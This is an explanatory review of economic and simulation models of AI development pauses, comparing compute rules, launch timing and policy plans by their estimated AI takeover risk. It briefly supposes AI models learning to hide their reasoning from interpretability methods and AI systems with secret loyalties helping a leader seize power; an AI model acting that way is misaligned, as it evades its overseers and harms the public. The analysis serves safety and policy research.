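| Rule | Fitted productivity | A quarter of it | Close to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 60% | 80% |
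| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, without delay | 46% | 68% | 75% |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | takeoff never ends |
| Older models for AI research | 68% | 87% | 92% |

In the first two columns, Gan has every rule except the no-delay rule use the full 12 months, and starts each pause at the best possible time. The last column keeps the main scenario's settings. With those settings, takeoff can't finish under the risk ceiling, because the final model's state hazard alone would be about 12 times the limit.

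The risk under the two pauses differs by 43 percentage points at the fitted productivity, mostly because of what the company does with its compute while it waits. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that a company could cut the risk from 75 to 51 percent without slowing development by moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in takeoff. Customers would receive 11.5 percent less service during that period. For the same loss of service, the best rule he tested that also slowed development lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Someone who campaigns for a pause without saying what companies should do with the freed compute could therefore miss most of the benefit.

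The risk ceiling, the AI Futures Project's preferred option, does surprisingly badly in Gan's simulation. Companies go at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, at about month 13, and then slow down just enough to stay below it. They therefore spend the extra time with the most dangerous systems. If safety research is weak, spending many months just below the ceiling can add up to more danger than passing quickly through the same levels.

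That result counts against a simple speed limit more than against the group's proposal. Real assessors could reward a company for choosing a safer design, monitoring its systems better or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But Gan's simulated company can only slow down and move the freed research compute to safety work.

### Early or late?

The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. It is confident that strong restrictions should begin by the time AI fully automates software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The members disagree about whether strong restrictions would be worthwhile now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) also favours a late pause, finding that the best strategy is often to move quickly to human-level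 AI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

In Gan's main scenario, the earliest pause lowers the risk most. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with research compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent if the company then returns to the original pace of development. Pausing early works best because the safety knowledge gained makes every later model safer, and because the models that exist during the pause are the least dangerous. By month 16.7, an extra month of waiting adds more risk than it removes, because the current model is already very dangerous and there is little development left for safety research to make safer.

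Gan then tests the argument for waiting. If safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, the best time to pause is still the beginning. If half of the early knowledge stops being useful for later models, the best time moves to month 2.1, but waiting until then is barely better than starting at once. If both are true, it moves to month 9.2, and the pause leaves a 27 percent risk instead of 30. On these assumptions, the choice between an early and a late pause changes the risk by about three percentage points, while either pause lowers it by at least 45. Waiting too long is a more serious mistake than pausing too early, and a government that planned a late pause might miss the right moment.

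### How robust are the results?

Gan reruns the calculation of the two productivity limits under different assumptions. Each limit is relative to the fitted productivity in that version.

| Version | No policy works below | Learn-then-replay works from |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0.22 | 0.64 |
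| Half of safety knowledge is lost during takeoff | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent | 0.57 | 0.69 |

Losing safety knowledge does the most damage. If methods developed on early models work only half as well on later ones, learn-then-replay fails even at the fitted productivity. This could easily happen. For example, a technique for reading a model's reasoning might stop working once models learned to hide that reasoning. A longer takeoff barely changes the limits, but it raises the share of five-year services that customers lose from 13 to 43 percent, because they would wait four years instead of two and a half.

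The limits in the last row stay the same because Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, so the row is less reassuring than it looks. Someone who puts the full-speed risk at 5 percent would have to promise a total hazard of no more than 0.0018 a month, about one twenty-seventh of the original ceiling of 0.0492. Gan doesn't examine what would happen if the ceiling stayed at its original level, which would be a much easier promise to keep.

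Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk can depend on a modelling choice. If safety research is half as productive as the fitted value and the underlying hazards stay the same, the full-speed risk rises to 93.5 percent and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent. If Gan instead rescales the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent despite the less productive research, the ceiling raises it to 82 percent. In both cases, the ceiling delays development by more than two years, so the regulator breaks the promise about speed.

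The main results all assume that companies obey the rules, regulators can measure the hazard, and compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. They also assume that the danger ends with takeoff, perhaps because AI systems that are still under control help to align their successors. In some side calculations, Gan lets the danger continue after takeoff. The risk ceiling then does much better, because safety knowledge gained late in takeoff also reduces the risk afterwards.

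### Accumulating compute

Critics of a pause often point out that chips would keep accumulating during it. When the pause ended, companies could use them all at once and advance faster than if they had never stopped. The AI Futures Project takes this concern seriously and calls the unused compute "dry tinder".

In Gan's model, a pause can lower the risk even if safety research achieves nothing during it, because the company then has more compute and passes through the dangerous later levels faster. With a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster passage removes 0.201 of state hazard. The risk falls by almost five percentage points. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 12.8.

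This result assumes that speed doesn't change the total step hazard. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, because developers have less time to test a model before they train the next one, a fast catch-up could easily cancel the benefit of the pause. It is safer to keep limiting capability research after the pause. Learn-then-replay does this by returning to the original pace and using the extra compute for safety, but it works only if the rules stay in force.

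An international pause could last much longer than a domestic one and leave far more unused compute if it collapsed. For that case, the AI Futures Project suggests arrangements that would let each side destroy the other's compute. Long restraint also has dangers that Gan's model doesn't include. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development.

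### Rivals who keep going

If one company or country pauses, another may take the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that voluntary restraint among companies achieves much less than a common rule. In the model, three competing companies finish takeoff in 18 months, with a risk of 75 percent. A rule chosen in their joint interest would stretch takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partway.

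A national law could bind all US companies but not Chinese ones, which could catch up during a pause. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could still pause for a limited time without losing its lead. It estimates that the lead is only four to eight months, but that Chinese companies would need about a year to close it during a pause, because much of their progress comes from learning from American models and algorithms. If China came close, US companies could speed up again. The group adds that US companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so in a race China might get the most dangerous systems almost as soon as they exist.

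*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds to the model a rival country that is six months behind and keeps developing at full speed. Gan fits its progress to the AI Futures Project's estimates, so the model doesn't test them independently. The global risk is 80 percent when both countries race, and 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and does more safety research. It rises to 97 percent under the risk ceiling and 87 percent under the restriction to older models, because both policies slow the leader late in takeoff and let the rival catch up when the systems are most dangerous.

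The fall to 29 percent depends on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes takeoff, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's from doing harm. If the rival also goes on to complete its own takeoff, the leader's pause lowers the global risk only from 99 to 94 percent. In that case, the same pause would lower the risk more, from 94 to 62 percent, if the rival's safety knowledge grew at the leader's normal rate instead of half that rate.

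## When is a delay worth what it costs?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Several models compare the deaths that advanced AI might prevent with the existential risk that a pause would remove. Depending on the assumptions, the best choice ranges from launching at once despite a 90 percent risk to waiting decades until the risk has fallen to about 1 percent.

### Growth against extinction

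Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how long a society should use an AI technology that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In the simplest version, AI raises consumption per person by g a year and carries an extinction risk of δ a year. Using it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, all the growth and all the risk arrive immediately. Society should keep using the AI until

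v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets from a year of consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year. One more year of AI then adds 0.1 years' worth of consumption to every future year. If the extinction risk is 1 percent, the expected loss is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06, which is less than the gain, so the extra year is worthwhile. If the risk is 2 percent, the expected loss is 0.12, which is more than the gain, so society should never switch the AI on.

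As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable compared with further consumption. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), so v(c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1).

The constant ū is set so that v equals 6 today. When γ is 1, utility is ū + ln c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, utility is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better.

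This is why the acceptable risk changes so sharply. At a risk of 1 percent a year, society should use AI until v reaches 10. If γ is 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise only 57 percent, which takes 4.5 years and carries a total risk of 4 percent.

Jones's fuller model is a single choice between having AI now and never having it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, there is a one-time chance δ that everyone dies at the start. If U is the total discounted utility of everyone who will live, society should accept any risk below

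δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI).

The table gives this limit for AI that raises growth to 10 percent and for a *singularity*, in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

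Longer lives raise the limit so much because extra years, unlike extra consumption, don't have diminishing returns in this model. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year on top of a 1 percent death rate. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes an endless series of good years a third more valuable. A 25 percent risk of extinction would exactly cancel that gain.

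Economists usually set γ above 1, and Jones finds the results at 1 or below unappealing because they would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar divide in a model where the danger grows with consumption. In that model, when γ is above 1, society should tolerate very little risk, however much AI speeds up growth. In a later talk, Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people.

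Giving more weight to the distant future has opposite effects in Jones's model, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If γ is 2 and AI brings a singularity, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent when the death rate stays the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent when AI halves the death rate. The 91 percent figure is a poor guide to a pause, because in the model people who refuse AI today keep the old death rate forever, whereas a ten-year delay would only postpone the lower one. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk, but he does not model this.

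### Adding a pause to the model

Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the missing option. It also lets the economy grow by 2 percent a year without AI, which weakens the case for taking risks. With γ near 1, growth of 10 percent a year with AI and a risk of 1 percent a year, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, it falls to zero.

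To calculate the optimal pause, Houlden assumes that AI would bring 30 percent growth and that each year of waiting lowers its annual risk by 10 or 20 percent. In his original table, pausing was optimal only when γ was near 1. For example, one optimal pause was 5 years, which would lower the annual risk from 1 percent to 0.6 percent, and another was 13 years, which would lower it from 1 percent to 0.27 percent. When γ was 2 or 3, it was optimal not to pause.

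Those zeros were wrong. In August 2025 Houlden reported that his code had settled on local optima, which were better than nearby answers but worse than some further away. With the corrected code, some pause is worthwhile at a γ of 2 and 3 too. He left the old table in the post, so readers who skip the note at the top will be misled.

The correction makes sense, because people who gain little from extra wealth lose little by waiting for it. With γ = 2 and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, Houlden's equations give a best pause of about 14 years at a 2 percent discount rate and about 5 years at 4 percent. Someone who discounts less because they give future generations more weight should wait longer.

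His finding that a six-month pause raises welfare only when γ is low may need the same correction. For γ = 2 and a 2 percent discount rate, the equations instead give a welfare gain of about 0.2 percent if the pause lowers the annual risk from 1 to 0.9 percent.

### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom counts years of life instead of consumption. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a *person-affecting* view, counting only people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If the only choice were superintelligence now or never, they would therefore live longer on average with superintelligence now, unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

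Like a patient, humanity can also wait for a better surgeon. Let m₀ = 1/40 be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 the rate afterwards. Let r be the rate at which safety research lowers the risk of launching. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9) = 0.105 and p* is 18.6 percent. People who face a 20 percent risk should then wait eight months.

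| Risk removed per year | 5% risk now | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

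The figure of 31 years comes from the formula. Bostrom's table has 14.3 in that cell, apparently copied from the cell beside it. Launching at once is best when the risk is low or research achieves little. A short pause is best when research is fast, because the research soon removes most of the danger. A wait of a decade or more is justified only when the risk is high and progress is slow or moderate.

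These results depend heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, p* at 10 percent progress would fall from 18.6 to 6.4 percent. People facing a 20 percent risk should then wait 11 years instead of eight months.

Discounting also favours waiting, because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97 to 44 percent. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the advice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good, the advice is again to launch at once.

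Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year of life less than the one before. This barely changes the results, because Bostrom's curvature parameter is 0.26, much lower than Jones's values of 2 and 3. The two papers disagree so much partly because Bostrom's parameter is based on studies of how people value longer lives, while Jones's values describe how people value consumption.

In the more realistic multiphase version, the speed of safety research varies. It removes 5 or 10 percent of the risk a year until AGI exists, then 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and less after that. Discounting at 3 percent and assuming that life would become twice as good, Bostrom gets these pauses for a world where AGI is already available:

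| Risk when AGI arrives | Best pause |
|---|---|
| 1% | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months |
| 20% or 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% or more | 6.3 years |

These are the points where research slows down in the model, so the answer depends largely on the assumed schedule. A pause of 1.3 years roughly halves the risk. If the risk starts at 50 percent, following Bostrom's rule therefore means launching when there is still a 26 percent chance that everyone dies.

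Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and pause afterwards depends partly on assuming that safety research becomes 11 to 23 times as fast once AGI exists. Gan's simulations usually favoured an early pause, but Gan tested only a threefold speed-up.

If ordinary medicine first cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause at an 80 percent risk would lengthen from 6.3 to 18 years. Safety tests can also delay a launch, because people can wait longer after a failed test, although they can launch sooner after a pass.

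### The replies

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sums up Bostrom's argument in *Import AI 445* (2026) as "we should go for it", and adds that slowing down might make sense at the very end but would be risky. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The accelerationist label fits Bostrom's advice about the years before AGI, when he often favours speed, but it leaves out the pause afterwards. Bostrom also says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could drive development underground or become permanent.

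A commenter on the LessWrong forum objected that ordinary people care about more than their own years of life, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but replied that concern for one's parents favours an earlier launch, just as concern for one's children favours a later one. He defends the person-affecting view as one voice in a "moral parliament", in which several moral theories share influence over a decision. This defence is reasonable, but it means that nobody should take the paper's launch dates as final advice.

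### Counting future generations

Suppose h is the yearly chance that waiting loses the prize altogether. Waiting a little longer lowers the launch risk p at the rate r × p, but loses a future worth (1 − p) at the rate h. The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

r × p = h × (1 − p), so p* = h/(h + r).

For people now alive, h is their own death rate, 2.5 percent a year. For someone who cares equally about all future generations, the main concern is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause during the wait. Individual deaths hardly matter on this view, because other people will be there to enjoy the benefits. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses this kind of comparison, and Gan notes that it is essentially the break-even condition for a pause.

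The table shows how long it is best to wait when the launch risk is 20 percent. The column for people now alive uses Bostrom's formula. For illustration, the other two columns use a background extinction risk of 0.1 or 1 percent a year and assume that a successful launch removes that risk.

| Launch risk removed per year | People now alive | Future generations, 0.1% background risk | Future generations, 1% background risk |
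|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at once | 79 years | at once |
| 10% | 8 months | 29 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 years | 3.8 years |

At 10 percent progress and a 0.1 percent background risk, counting future generations lengthens the wait from eight months to 29 years. By then the launch risk would be under 1 percent, but about half of the people now alive would have died. In expectation, 6.4 billion of today's eight billion people would survive an immediate launch, but only 3.8 billion would live to benefit from a launch 29 years later.

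The late launch raises the chance that humanity has a long future from 80 to 96 percent. When every life counts equally, this gain outweighs the loss of 2.6 billion existing people if the future would contain more than about 16 billion other people, twice the present population. The longer wait can therefore be better even if humanity will have far fewer than trillions of descendants.

Binder was nevertheless surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that even larger risks would be rational for selfish actors, since they will soon die anyway. Safer methods might then tempt them to launch earlier, which would cancel some of the methods' benefit.

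### When faster progress is safer

The background risk may depend on how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that stagnation is not safe in a world that already has nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses. If the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology and never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. If that risk does eventually fall towards zero, faster progress shortens the dangerous period.

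For example, suppose the world needs 50 years to pass through a dangerous stage with a risk of 0.5 percent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.25, so the total risk is 22 percent. If all technology developed twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the total risk would fall to 12 percent. Stopping development halfway through the stage would leave people exposed to the danger forever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also explain why the risk might fall. As people get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. Risk may therefore rise at first and later decline, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The declining value of further consumption leads the society in Jones's model to refuse AI, but in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model it makes growth safer in the long run.

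Speed no longer helps if the danger is step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. If doubling the speed also made each advance twice as dangerous, the total in the example would rise from 22 to 39 percent. The newer version, quoted in *Strategy* (2026), accepts that faster growth can raise transition risk in this way. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) still concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

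Critics doubt that wealth would bring safety. Thorstad objected that an early draft treated consumption as the source of danger, when new technology is more plausible. In the 2024 version, the danger rises with technology, and its authors believe this answers his objection. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argued that rich countries will still build dangerous weapons if they fear being conquered. Another, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, pointed out that society could spend a larger share of its resources on safety without changing its growth rate.

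The result also has little bearing on a pause in frontier AI, because it is mainly an argument against general stagnation. It concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that changing the order in which technologies are developed can do more to reduce risk, for example by developing vaccines before the tools for engineering pathogens. A pause that stops AI capabilities research while safety research continues would change the order of development.

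### Values and facts

Some of these disputes would remain even if everyone agreed completely about AI. At a 20 percent launch risk, people who accept the same forecasts can prefer a wait of eight months or one of 29 years because they disagree about whether future people count, which no experiment can settle.

Bostrom's dispute with MIRI is more about facts. If the launch risk is 99 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 35 years, even though it leaves out everyone not yet born. If the risk is 99 percent and research doesn't lower it, the best choice is never to launch. Better evidence about the danger and the speed of safety research could therefore bring the two sides closer without changing anyone's ethics.

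The discount rate mixes values with facts. Part of it may be a preference for the present, and part may be the risk of extinction from other causes, since a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction has the same effect as discounting the future by 1 percent a year. Two people who use the same rate may therefore hold quite different moral views.

The same is true of γ. Economists can estimate it from how people handle ordinary risks to their income, but nobody has observed how much people would enjoy thousands of times today's wealth. Houlden reports Trammell's point that new products might raise the ceiling on wellbeing, since even infinite wealth would have bought much less a thousand years ago. If AI invents things that people value as much as modern medicine, Jones's limits at γ = 2 are too low.

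People who agree on the facts and the ethics can still have conflicting interests. If safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with ten years to live should want a launch once the risk falls below 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls below 13 percent. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

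## How much is political agreement worth next to technical work?

A pause in AI development that would save many lives is worth little to a funder if nobody will impose it. Some models therefore list the ways that governments and companies might handle advanced AI, and estimate how likely and how dangerous each one is. A funder can use these estimates to compare a campaign for one of the safer approaches with technical research that would reduce the danger under a riskier one.

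### The sum over policy worlds

Let P be the probability of a policy world and R the risk of catastrophe in it. If the worlds don't overlap and together cover every possibility, then

total risk = Σ P(world) × R(world).

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AI developers cooperate and an 80 percent chance that they race. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 10 percent with cooperation and 60 percent with a race, the total risk is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 60 = 50 percent.

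The derivatives of this sum with respect to P and R give the values of political and technical work. Political work moves probability from one world to another:

reduction in total risk = probability moved × [R(race) − R(cooperation)].

Each percentage point moved from the race to cooperation is worth 0.5 points of total risk. Technical work lowers the risk within a world:

reduction in total risk = P(world) × reduction in R(world).

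Cutting the risk in a race by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.8 points, while the same cut under cooperation lowers it by 0.2. This calculation leaves out costs, so a funder still has to estimate how much a grant would reduce each risk.

Political and technical work also change each other's value. If research lowers the risk in a race from 60 to 40 percent, each point of probability moved to cooperation lowers total risk by only 0.3 points. But some research may need years that a race doesn't allow. If such research lowers the risk under cooperation from 10 to 5 percent and doesn't change the risk in a race, each point moved lowers total risk by 0.55 points. People who expect alignment research to succeed under pressure therefore have less reason to fund diplomacy than people who think the research needs time.

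### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt applied this reasoning to misalignment in October 2025, estimating takeover risks from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. Plan A depends on international cooperation. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for safety work. Plans C and D depend on a single company, and Plan E involves almost no dedicated effort.

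Moving one percentage point of probability from E to A therefore lowers the total risk by 0.01 × (75 − 7) = 0.68 percentage points, or 68 basis points. Achieving the same reduction through technical research would cost about $1.8 billion at Sempere's median price of $27 million per basis point.

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go to Plans C and D, even though this makes diplomacy look like the obvious priority. This is partly because the value of safety work is proportional to the chance that someone will use it. A research programme designed to take ten years is of little use to a company with a few months. Under Plan C, the company would work on misalignment during its short lead and then quickly hand further work to AI systems, perhaps in a makeshift way. Under Plan D, a small team inside the company would use AI systems to do what useful research it could and prepare for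 a handover that was at least plausibly safe.

Greenblatt's conclusion supports political work as well as technical work. Moving from Plan D to Plan C also takes political will, but it means persuading a company's leaders and staff instead of two rival governments. Under Plan E, where hardly anyone is working on safety, Greenblatt advises building political will first.

### The plans in AI 2040

Greenblatt later wrote *AI 2040* with Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead. The AI Futures Project presents its Plan A as a recommendation that is "plausible enough to aim for", and not as a prediction. The scenario reuses Greenblatt's letters for somewhat different plans, which a US president chooses between in 2029:

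- *Plan A, a verified slowdown.* The United States and China declare their AI chips, inspect each other's data centres and pause new training. Development resumes in 2030 under shared rules, with almost all research public. It pauses again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and alignment research continues until 2040.
- *Plan B, sabotage.* The United States damages China's AI programme and spends the longer lead on safety.
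- *Plan C, burning the lead.* The leading US company slows down for at least a month. In a variant called C+, domestic regulation buys at least two months.
- *Plan D, a race.* Companies develop AI at nearly full speed and devote at least 1 percent of their resources to safety.
- *Plan S, a shutdown.* Countries stop frontier development indefinitely but keep using existing models.

Lifland compared most of these plans in a supplement, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reproduces the estimates. The table converts Lifland's estimated chances of avoiding a takeover into takeover risks. The last column gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assign to each plan.

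| Plan | Length of takeoff | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B, sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C, burning the lead | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D, race | about 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. All five authors think the race is the most likely plan.

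This calculation of total risk uses probabilities near the middle of the authors' ranges: 9 percent for Plan A, 12 for B, 16 for C+, 15 for C and 38 for D. The remaining 10 percent covers everything else, including a shutdown. With Lifland's risks, the five plans contribute about 55 percentage points to the total risk, including 28.5 from Plan D, the race.

On these numbers, moving one point of probability from the race to Plan A lowers overall risk by 0.47 points. Cutting risk under the race by one point lowers overall risk by 0.38 points, and the same cut under Plan A lowers it by only 0.09. But research that cut risk by one point under all five plans would lower overall risk by 0.9 points, almost twice as much as the political shift. Safety methods that work under many policies are therefore especially valuable.

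The supplement also estimates that researchers put in 200 years of safety work in the race and a million under Plan A, 5,000 times as much. Lifland's risk estimates imply that the cumulative hazard is only about 4.2 times lower under Plan A. If researcher time caused the whole difference and every doubling of it had the same proportional effect, each doubling would cut the hazard by 11 percent. Doubling safety research in the race would then lower the race's risk from 75 to 71 percent and the total risk by about 1.6 points, as much as moving 3.3 points of probability to Plan A. The true effect is probably smaller, because Plan A also provides 200,000 times as much compute for safety and lets outsiders check the research.

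Published accounts give different figures for how likely the authors think Plan A is. Hamamoto uses 3 to 15 percent, from Lifland's supplement. 80,000 Hours' summary of its interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, gives 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it". The looser definition may explain the difference. Kokotajlo may also have changed his mind, since Lawfare advertises a podcast in which he explains why he had already revised his estimate. The 3 to 15 percent range fits the table better because it comes from the same supplement as the risks.

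The probability assigned to Plan A matters more for the value of technical work than for that of political work. Removing one percentage point of risk under Plan A lowers overall risk by 0.03 points if the plan has a 3 percent chance of happening, and by 0.2 points if it has a 20 percent chance. Moving one percentage point of probability from the race to Plan A lowers overall risk by 0.47 points in either case, although this may be much harder to do if the plan is unlikely.

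### Similar tables, different priorities

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt both signed *AI 2040* and give the race almost the same probability. Their estimates still imply different priorities because they disagree about how well a company could handle the danger without a treaty. The last three rows of this table are calculated from their estimates.

| | Kokotajlo | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the race | 30% | 28% |
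| Takeover risk in the race | 90% | 45% |
| Takeover risk under Plan C | about 70% | about 20% |
| Takeover risk under Plan A (range for all the authors) | 19–30% | 19–30% |
| Value of moving one point from the race to Plan A | 0.60–0.71 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Value of moving one point from the race to Plan C | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Value of removing one point of risk from the race | 0.30 | 0.28 |

By Kokotajlo's estimates, making Plan A one percentage point more likely is worth at least three times as much as doing the same for Plan C. By Greenblatt's, the two are worth about the same, or Plan C is worth more. A company's leaders are probably easier to persuade than two governments, so it makes sense that Greenblatt focuses on companies.

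The comparison is rough because the figures for Plan C come from the main scenario, while the others come from the supplement and rest on looser assumptions. Lifland's estimate of the risk under Plan C is about 50 percent in the scenario and 60 percent in the supplement. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan A also seems to have risen, from 7 percent in 2025 to at least 19 percent, though the earlier figure may have assumed a better version of the plan.

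Priorities also depend on whether the funder wants to avoid a takeover or to reach a great future. Lifland gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding a takeover and a 42 percent chance of a great future. The second is lower partly because AI systems could obey people and still help a president or chief executive become a dictator. In the race, the chances are 25 percent and 10 percent, so 40 percent of the outcomes without a takeover are great. If that proportion stays the same, removing one point of takeover risk from the race raises the overall chance of a great future by 0.38 × 0.4 = 0.15 points. Moving one point of probability from the race to Plan A raises it by 0.32 points. A point of political progress is then worth 2.1 points of technical progress in the race, compared with 1.2 when only takeovers count.

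Some critics think Plan A would concentrate power. Hamamoto reports commentator Séb Krier's objection that expanding state power in the name of transparency carries risks. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo responds to similar worries by arguing that a slowdown stops any one group from building a huge lead, and that public research makes it harder to give AI systems secret loyalties. A funder who found Krier's argument stronger would lower their estimate of Plan A's chance of a great future without changing their estimate of its takeover risk.

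A table that lists the plans separately also leaves out how one can lead to another. Kokotajlo, for example, now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. On Lifland's numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from the race to domestic regulation (C+) is worth 0.20 points. If a quarter of the worlds with domestic regulation later reached a verified slowdown, the same shift would be worth about 0.27 points.

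### The case for a longer halt

*AI 2040* is sympathetic to a shutdown and says it might be better than Plan A. It also concedes that a shutdown is simpler, so well-meaning regulators would find it harder to get wrong. Its main objection is that even a well-run shutdown might collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. By then, alignment researchers would have made less progress than under Plan A, because they would have had only today's models to study.

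This disagreement depends on estimates of how long a halt would last and how dangerous Plan A would be. Suppose a lasting halt carries a 5 percent risk and a halt that collapses carries the 75 percent risk of the race. If a halt has probability h of lasting, its overall risk is 75 − 70h percent, which is lower than Plan A's 28 percent only if h is above 67 percent. Someone more pessimistic about alignment might put the risk at 95 percent for the race and 60 percent for Plan A, and should then prefer the halt if it has more than a 39 percent chance of lasting.

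Scott Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the delay should last decades at most. His biggest worry is that the agreement would fall apart. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would also make dangerous AI easier to train in secret, and the risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics would keep adding up during the delay.

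Kokotajlo adds that under Plan A, regulators could keep the public projects ahead of any secret one, whereas a complete halt would give a secret project time to overtake everyone. But he told 80,000 Hours that he might support a shutdown instead if it proved more feasible and stable.

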